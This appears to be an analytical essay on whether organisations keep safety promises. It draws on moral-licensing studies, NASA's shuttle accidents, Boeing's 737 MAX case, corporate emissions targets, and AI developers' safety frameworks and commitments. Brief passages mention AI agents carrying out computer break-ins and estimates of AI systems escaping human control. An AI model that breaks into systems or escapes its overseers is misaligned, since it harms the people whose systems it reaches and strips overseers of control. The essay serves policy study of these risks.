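Researchers disagree about when a good deed leads people to keep behaving well (consistency) and when it leads them to feel free to behave worse (licensing). *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a literature review, concludes that people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how a good deed reflects their values, and toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Donnelly and colleagues list other proposals, such as that good deeds lead to consistency if they require a sacrifice and to licensing if they don't. By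 this reasoning, a developer that gave up revenue to delay a model would be more likely to put safety first next time, while one that only signed a statement might become less careful.

However, when Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that drew attention to a good deed with those that drew attention to the person's moral identity, they found no reliable difference. Even the same task can give opposite results. When three teams asked people to write about their own good qualities, participants became less generous in one study, more generous in another, and no more or less generous in the third. Nobody can yet predict whether a good deed will make someone behave better or worse afterwards, so a developer's leaders shouldn't count on one good deed leading to another either.

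### Firms that do good

Company staff may also treat their employer's good deeds as an excuse for their own lapses. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested this by hiring people online to transcribe images, without telling them they were in a study. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers deliberately paid part of the wage in advance. A worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that the images were unreadable.

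*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* describes a firm that introduced corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary efforts to benefit society, for some workers. The published version, which covers more than 1,500 people, reports that this led 24% more workers to shirk. An earlier draft, which covered more than 3,000, reported 20%. Both are relative increases, so if 10 workers in 100 would have shirked anyway, a 24% increase would raise that to 12 or 13.

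These people did real work for real pay, which makes the experiment more realistic than a question about cement. But they may have shirked because they thought a charitable firm would be lenient, rather than because its charity made them feel entitled. They also worked remotely, where Rotella and colleagues would expect little licensing, although the workers knew an employer would receive their work.

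Burbano and Chiles (2018) found signs of the opposite among full-time workers in the United States, who said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good, apparently because they would feel worse about it. These workers were only predicting their own behavior, so they may have overstated their honesty. Still, an AI developer's employees probably have more in common with full-time staff than with people hired for one transcription job, especially if they joined because of the company's mission.

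In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong examined the records of 49 large American firms and found that those which had behaved more responsibly towards society later behaved more irresponsibly. The link was stronger when the chief executive cared more about displaying moral character in public. This is the evidence closest to a developer's position because it concerns the real conduct of large firms.

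The sample of 49 firms is also small, and nobody assigned the firms at random to do good, so the result could have other explanations. Large, prominent companies may attract more praise and more scandal because more people examine them. The order of events may also mislead, because a firm that expects trouble has a reason to do something admirable first.

Individuals sometimes seem to build up moral credentials before doing something that could look bad. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants made more effort to show they were not racist when told they would soon have to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate. If companies behave similarly, a burst of good works may be a warning that the leaders already have something doubtful in mind, even if the good works do not cause it. The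 experiment is only weak evidence for this idea, because it comes from the same literature that has replicated so badly.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Admitting to a conflict of interest can also feel like a good deed. In Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and some of these had to disclose that incentive. Blanken and colleagues note in their review that the advisers who disclosed their conflict gave more corrupt advice than those who did not.

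Licensing is one explanation, since an adviser who has warned a client may feel free to mislead him. The advisers may also have exaggerated because they expected clients to discount their advice, which requires no feeling of moral credit. Later results from the same researchers varied widely. The comparisons that Blanken and colleagues collected from those researchers' 2010 paper range from slightly below zero to about 0.4 or more.

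Disclosure had a better effect when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it, so that they could truthfully report having none. In the coin experiment, the researchers set how advisers would be paid, so the advisers could not avoid the conflict.

An AI developer that needs revenue from its next model will inevitably have a financial interest in concluding that it is safe. Disclosing that interest might leave its staff feeling that they had dealt with the problem. But the company can often fix a particular danger, such as a weak safeguard, before it has to report on it. A duty to publish would give it a reason to do so, at least if the report named specific faults and came out before the release decision.

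### Could safety work license risk-taking at a developer?

A developer could draw moral licence from a reputation for caution, from employing well-known safety researchers, or from publishing risk reports, as Anthropic does. Its leaders could treat any of these as credit that excuses a hurried release, or as proof that their company's releases must be well considered, even when hurried.

The strongest remaining evidence for moral licensing concerns people who know that others are watching, as a prominent developer does. But the observers in those experiments had generally met the participants only minutes earlier, while journalists and regulators remember a company's promises for years, and some look for hypocrisy. A reputation for safety may therefore make a lapse more damaging to the company. Few outsiders can see when a company shortens a safety test internally, and the results for unobserved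 people suggest that past good deeds would make little difference to such decisions.

Outsiders could also mistake sensible behaviour for licensing. If safety research makes a model less dangerous, the developer may reasonably release it sooner. It would be licensing only if the research made leaders more willing to accept a risk it had not reduced. For example, stopping a model from helping people make biological weapons doesn't justify shortening tests of whether it can hack into computers.

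No one has tested for licensing at an AI developer. A developer could do so by randomly dividing its staff into three equal groups. The first would read about the company's recent safety achievements in an unrelated area, the second about its safety values, and the third about something neutral, such as its offices. All three would then judge realistic release decisions, each with an ambiguous test result. If licensing occurs, the first group should approve more releases than the third. If good deeds instead lead people to act consistently with them, reading about the achievements should reduce approvals, and reading about the values might reduce them further.

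Comparing two of these groups would take about 700 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, but only about 63 in each for an effect of 0.5. Most developers could therefore rule out a large effect, but several would have to pool their staff to rule out a small one.

Such an exercise would still measure what people approve on paper. To study real conduct, researchers would need dated internal records of safety announcements, skipped or shortened tests, and how close rivals were to a release. They would also have to account for release pressure, because companies often publish safety work together with a new model, when the pressure to hurry is greatest anyway. A stronger test would use announcements whose timing had nothing to do with a release, such as an award to the company's safety team or a journal's acceptance of an old paper. If several developers took more shortcuts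 on unrelated tests after such news, licensing would be a likely explanation.

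## What other organisations predicted about themselves and what happened

The experiments so far mostly tested individuals, but an AI developer's promise commits a whole company. Some organisations outside AI have made forecasts or promises that can be checked against later events. NASA staff estimated how often the agency would lose a space shuttle, Boeing promised to reform after two crashes, and more than a thousand companies set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020.

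### How often NASA expected to lose a shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, led by former secretary of state William Rogers. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared what different NASA staff believed about the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew.

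In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman wrote that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk per mission was 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million.

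Feynman reported the engineers' estimate after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced it. But it also fits the 110 flights that followed Challenger, one of which ended in disaster. The managers were confident before the accident. In a safety analysis from February 1985, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The students who based their exam forecasts on their target scores made a similar mistake.

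NASA also had a record of comparable cases. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might reduce the failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew.

Feynman suggested two possible explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they had so little contact with their own engineers. Only the second explanation would mean that they overrated themselves.

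The managers were also predicting how a machine would perform rather than how they themselves would act, but the shuttle's safety depended partly on whether they would stop flights when a part malfunctioned.

### How damage came to seem normal

NASA kept launching shuttles after finding that the O-rings did not perform as designed. In a chapter of a history of spaceflight published by NASA, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains this as "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat as normal something their own rules define as a fault.

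The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but one O-ring eroded on the second flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and accepted the erosion. That decision became a precedent for the next one. Later flights often came back with less damage or none, so the engineers thought they understood the problem. When the damage was worse than before, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected, and NASA lowered its official rating of the danger.

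In January 1985, NASA launched a shuttle after three exceptionally cold nights, and gas burned through to a booster's backup seal. NASA thought Florida was unlikely to be so cold again and put off collecting data on how cold affected the seals. A year later, forecasters predicted unprecedented cold for Challenger's launch. Engineers at Morton-Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay but had no test data to support it. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

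Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA would approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Its staff then argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that they might be right about the blades, but he thought the launch schedule had caused the changes, because engineers could not work fast enough to satisfy the original rules.

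Vaughan warns against judging these decisions by what happened later. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and parts of it behaved unexpectedly on every mission. When NASA recognised a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, it stopped flying until engineers had fixed the problem. Its managers could therefore have promised to stop flying if the shuttle became unsafe, and believed they were keeping that promise.

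Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if necessary has the same weakness. A company could accept one ambiguous test result, then a slightly worse one, and never conclude that it should stop.

One part of NASA kept its standards. An independent group tested the shuttle's flight software the way a suspicious customer would, and treated every error as serious. Feynman saw no sign of loosened rules there, although managers had suggested cutting the tests. The software team worked for the same agency and to the same launch schedule, so pressure alone does not explain what happened to the seals. Software may also be easier to test thoroughly than a rocket joint.

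### What became of the lessons of Challenger

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created a new safety office. In September 2001 a senior official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. Seventeen months later, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

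The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that the changes NASA made after Challenger had been "undone over time" by managers. The new safety office never received the direct authority the Rogers Commission had recommended. The shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut its safety staff on the assumption that contractors would do more of the work. In at least one case, the same person held three safety jobs.

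Foam damage had meanwhile become as routine as O-ring erosion once was. When a large piece of foam hit another shuttle in October 2002, managers set a deadline for fixing the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. They were hurrying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

The board also found that the reforms had contributed to false confidence, because NASA staff assumed that so much change had made the system safe. "It didn't get fixed last time," said Steven Wallace, a board member, in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*.

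The official's claim in 2001 may still have been roughly right, since an organisation can become safer and yet overestimate how long its reforms will last. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 110, though two accidents are too few to measure a change in risk.

Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of its chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. But the missed deadlines and staff cuts are documented, whether or not her theory is right.

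### Boeing's promise after two crashes

NASA had no direct competitor for its shuttle flights, but Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a rival's new fuel-efficient aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government. They alleged that two employees had deceived the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about a flight-control system to spare airlines the cost of more demanding pilot training.

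In January 2021 Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". The agreement was a commitment device because Boeing would face prosecution if it broke the terms.

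In May 2024 the US Department of Justice declared that Boeing had broken their 2021 agreement. The department acknowledged progress, including a stronger compliance office (the staff who check that a company obeys the law) and training on honesty towards regulators. But it found that Boeing had not extended its compliance programme far enough into its factories. In risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing recognised that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy. Senior executives still gave priority to moving planes through the factories, and the compliance office took no part in the assessments. At a plant in South Carolina, workers who did not understand the rules had stamped unfinished work as complete.

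Boeing disagreed, telling Quartz and other outlets, "We believe that we have honored the terms of that agreement". Only the department could decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement, so no court tested the finding. MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024) notes that the department's letter did not mention the panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in mid-air that January. The accident may still have made prosecutors less forgiving.

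Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would put $1.1 billion towards fines, compensation for the victims' families, and safety and quality, and could choose its own compliance consultant. The same judge dismissed the charge that November. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the new agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public, but that he had no power to refuse it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It declined to rehear the case in May 2026, according to Curley (2026) in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

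Boeing's leaders may well have meant their promise. They made the most progress in communicating with regulators, where the original deception had occurred, and less in the factories, where reform would have slowed production. The promise also concerned fraud, so breaking it does not by itself show that Boeing's planes were less safe.

Boeing paid more money but avoided a conviction, so the threat of prosecution was weaker than it had looked in 2021. A developer that wants its own promise to be credible has to consider whether the people who can impose the penalty will still want to if it breaks the promise.

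### A thousand emissions targets

The shuttle and Boeing cases are well documented because they ended badly. Investigators rarely write long reports about an organisation that promised to be careful and was, or about one that ignored warnings and got away with it. These cases can show how forecasts go wrong, but not how often. They also can't show that normalization of deviance usually leads to disaster, because the investigators started from the fault that killed people and worked backwards. Organisations may tolerate many other faults for decades without harm.

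Climate targets provide a larger sample, which includes successes. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their progress to CDP, which collects environmental data from firms. The targets ran for more than three years and on average required a cut of about 24%.

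| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the final result but kept reporting to CDP. Finnair, Finland's national airline, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

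Some companies had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one, so not every target that disappeared was a failure. Jiang and her co-authors used the companies' own data to work out the results for targets that set a fixed amount of emissions to cut, and 63% of those that disappeared would have been missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 28% of the companies missed their targets, more than three times the share that reported missing them.

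Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. But companies in low-emission industries met their targets 70% of the time, compared with 56% in high-emission industries, where cutting emissions is probably harder.

The 88 companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Only three received press coverage for missing them. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' share prices, environmental ratings or general press coverage, or in the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. Announcing a target, however, had improved both ratings and coverage.

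The three companies that the press covered had all admitted their failure in their own reports. In the days around the news, shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell 4% and 6% relative to what market movements would predict. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may do better to quietly drop a target than to admit that it missed one.

Like these targets, a developer's safety promise is usually voluntary, it earns goodwill when the company announces it, and the company can replace it with a different promise before anyone checks the result.

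But safety promises seem likely to be harder to keep under pressure than climate targets. They often depend on a judgement, such as whether a model is dangerous, rather than on a number and a date. A company can catch up after a bad year for emissions, but a developer that releases a model without testing it can't undo the release. A rival's sudden success also rarely gives a company a reason to abandon its climate target overnight. However, AI developers attract far more scrutiny than the average company with a climate target.

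The study can't show whether the companies were overconfident, because none of them said how likely they thought they were to succeed. If about 72% met their targets, 90% confidence would have been too high and 70% about right.

### How sound individual forecasts can add up to a bad one

An organisation can break a promise even if everyone in it has predicted their own behaviour correctly. The simplest reason is that people leave. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of keeping a promise if she is still in charge when it is tested, but there is an even chance that a successor will have taken over by then, with only a 50% chance of keeping it. Her prediction of 90% for herself is correct, but the company's chance is 70%. NASA's administrators, the Congress that funded it and the president all changed in the seventeen years between the two shuttle accidents, but the pressure to do more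 with less money remained.

Dividing a task among many people causes a different problem. If keeping a promise requires five departments to do their part, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the company has only a 77% chance of keeping it, even though each department could truthfully call itself reliable.

Boeing's dealings with the FAA show how a company can mislead a regulator before any individual has lied. In 2015, Boeing employees correctly told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that the new flight-control system worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing then extended the system to much lower speeds. It told the FAA staff who judged whether the plane was airworthy, but not the training group. In November 2016, one of the pilots who had given the 2015 briefing noticed the change in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the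 regulators (unknowingly)".

According to the facts Boeing accepted, the two then deliberately concealed the change, though a jury later acquitted a technical pilot of charges over his role.

Shared responsibility can also leave nobody feeling responsible. Before each shuttle launch, every manager involved had to sign a statement that the shuttle was safe to fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this made no one accountable, because each manager relied on the others' signatures.

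Warnings can also get lost before they reach the people who could act on them. At NASA, engineers' warnings passed through several levels of review, and staff at each level had to shorten them and reach agreement. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger would probably have refused if they had known all the facts. A senior manager who predicted that he would stop a launch if the seals were dangerous may therefore have been right about himself. NASA launched despite objections from engineers at Morton-Thiokol, so an engineer who predicted that he would object would also have been right.

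The political scientist Todd La Porte, writing in the same NASA volume as Vaughan, found that unusually reliable organisations reward people for discovering and reporting errors and do not punish those who made them. He also stressed outside oversight, such as by congressional committees. But he noted that researchers know least about how organisations maintain these habits for decades.

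## AI companies' safety promises compared with their conduct

Frontier AI developers began making formal safety promises only in 2023, so their record is much shorter than NASA's or Boeing's, though more directly relevant.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including promises to test AI models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues audited all 16 companies, using only what each had published about itself by the end of 2024.

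The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reported its safety tests. Two of them separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies racing hardest to build advanced AI therefore scored better, but racing may not have made them more careful, since they also had more models to report on and most of them signed earlier.

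Companies scored highest on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. But many got full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The paper reports two averages for this, 17% and 23%, because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another.

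All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Boeing likewise made less progress on reforms that would have slowed production. However, the 11 companies that reported no evaluations include software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which may have had less to test for.

A company may have kept a promise even where it scored zero in this audit. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its model weights well while keeping its methods secret to thwart thieves. The version that companies signed in July 2023 also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to their existing products.

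Wang and colleagues' audit was generous in other ways. For example, it gave Meta a point for protecting children because the company worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. The true share of promises kept could be higher or lower than 53%.

At least eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with those accounts. Meta claimed credit for sharing information with governments and other companies when it had only released material to the public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't specify that the rewards covered its AI systems. These companies may have sincerely overrated themselves, but they also had an interest in looking good, and the commitments were vague enough for honest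 people to read them differently.

### What became of eight promises

The table lists promises that are somewhat easier to check, including some that developers kept.

| Date | Promise | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: no military use of their AI | Dropped between 2024 and 2026 |
| July 2023 | OpenAI: 20% of the computing power it had secured for alignment research, over four years | Apparently dropped in 2024 |
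| July 2023 | Google: report on the abilities and safety of new models | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 |
| September 2023 | Anthropic: pause if its safety measures fell behind its models | Revised in February 2026 |
| May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit: publish a safety framework by early 2025 | 12 of 20 had published one by December 2025 |
| February 2025 | xAI: finish its draft framework within three months | Late, in August 2025 |
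| April 2025 | OpenAI: halt work on any model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified safeguards | Largely kept in August 2026 |
| 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: support a pause if rivals in several countries stop too | Not yet tested |

OpenAI made its promise about computing power when it set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

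OpenAI never made clear whether it was promising 20% every year or 20% spread over four years. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. But the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it should have become easier to keep as the company grew.

OpenAI now spends heavily on some safety work. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. The figure matches OpenAI's earlier 20% pledge only by coincidence. That pledge was for research into making models behave well, which is different from monitoring them for bad behaviour.

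In a much smaller lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, which summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Google described the March release as experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

The three-week delay mattered because the public was already using the model. Google's explanation also resembles NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades, since calling a release experimental lets a company say that its usual duties do not apply yet. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025.

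### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the promise by then. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI among those that fell short. Four more organisations signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an AI evaluation group. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. The other eight included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither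 had published a full framework by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged both to do so.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but took six, and released its Grok 4 model in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute still gave the company a D for its framework in 2026. Its reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, so xAI could exceed its own limit and carry on.

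Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence that a company will be careful, because a company can follow a framework that commits it to very little without giving anything up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the industry's best existing practices would have scored 54%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

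### Promises kept at a cost

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is probably the clearest case of a developer slowing down because it had promised to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

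OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, before it had proof that the model had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, after further tests, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

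OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Several facts limit how much this shows. Some work on Astra continued under the new rules, so whether OpenAI kept its promise to the letter depends on whether those rules amounted to the safeguards it had promised to specify, and OpenAI was the judge of that. OpenAI also had a strong reason to tighten security with or without a framework, because its AI agents had carried out the break-ins it disclosed in July. Outsiders know about the costs only from OpenAI. The company released Astra that September.

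Even so, a company that cared only about speed could have judged the test results inconclusive. OpenAI's leaders predicted in 2025 that they would stop for a danger of this kind, and in 2026 they mostly did. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, so its conduct may next be measured against a different promise.

Anthropic also applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. This precaution was presumably a burden on the company, but a far smaller one than withholding the model would have been.

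The record on military work is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans. Anthropic then kept two narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract over them, although reviewers for the institute's index still criticised its other military work. A forecast based on Anthropic's "values" would therefore have been wrong about either the broad ban it gave up or the narrower limits it kept.

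### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI also added an escape clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day of its publication.

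*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the 13 safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. It found that at least six compared a model's risks with those of rival models, explicitly or by implication. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

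Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it lowered them, it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

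In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety measures would depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allowed itself to relax security if rivals' public models were about as capable and less secure. Meta's definition of danger also takes other models into account, counting a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.

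There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's similar model lacks them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, strict safeguards may be a heavy burden and protect almost nobody. Such a clause can also make a developer's promise more honest. If the developer expects to give way under pressure, saying so predicts its conduct more accurately than promising it never will.

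### How matching a rival could raise the total risk

Williams and colleagues argue that when one company lowers its safeguards, the total risk often rises, even if a less careful company's model is already available. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may not know that the less careful company's model would help him, or he may find it hard to switch to. If a better-known company relaxes its safeguards, he gets help he would not otherwise have found. He may also get further by using two models with different strengths than by using either alone.

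The risk of accidents depends even less on whether a worse model exists. If one company's chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second company that drops its protections exposes its own users to the same danger. The GovAI researchers give a similar example about AI systems escaping human control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing this, a second could double the overall risk. Ten independent models would raise it to nearly 10%.

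The clauses could also weaken standards across the industry. One careless developer could allow several others to relax their safeguards at once. Or each developer could add a little risk, and these risks could accumulate without anyone deciding to accept the total, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. Few other industries would allow such clauses. Williams and her co-authors find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it be less safe because a competitor has killed more people.

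To use the clause properly, a company has to know how capable its rival's model is. This is difficult even for a company's own model, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 shows. Rivals publish results from tests that are hard to compare, and they may exaggerate. The company must also judge the rival's safeguards, some of which the rival will keep secret. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

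### Asking a company to compare itself with others

These clauses make safety depend on a kind of comparison people tend to get wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards or underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could make this worse.

Suppose two developers' safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous requests, but each developer underestimates the other's rate by 20 percentage points. The first thinks its rival stops 70%, so it cuts its own rate to 80% and believes it is still stricter. The second then thinks the first stops only 60%, and cuts its own rate to 70%. After one more cut each, they stop 60% and 50%. After each cut, the developer that made it believes it is ten points stricter than its rival, but it is actually ten points laxer.

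A developer can believe it is safer than a rival without being vain, because it sees all its own precautions and only some of the rival's. The problem remains even if developers judge their rivals correctly, as people in the holier-than-thou experiments roughly judged others, because overrating their own safeguards has much the same effect.

OpenAI's clause offers some protection, since a public announcement would give the rival a chance to correct the mistake. But the framework leaves the decision to the company. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders. An outside body that could inspect both companies' safeguards in confidence would be better placed to compare them.

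OpenAI's August 2026 announcements about Astra do not mention the clause. The company therefore seems to have slowed down without using the exception it had written for itself, although this may be only because no rival had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Using the clause could also weaken OpenAI's legal defense if harm followed, because, as the GovAI researchers point out, a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it can hardly tell a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

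The calls for a pause in the last row of the table depend even more on what rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Such a promise is easy to keep because no developer has to do anything until all the others agree.

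### Why the table does not give a success rate

Counting the rows would not give a reliable estimate of how often developers keep their promises. Many of these promises, like the NASA and Boeing cases, are well known because something went wrong. The promises also differ too much to count equally. Finishing a document three months late is a much smaller failure than abandoning a pledge to pause.

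The Seoul commitments come closer to a fair sample because they include every company that signed, whatever it did next. Twelve of the 20 companies, or 60%, wrote a framework. If the companies had acted independently, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. The figure also covers only writing a framework, which is much easier than following one when a rival is ahead.

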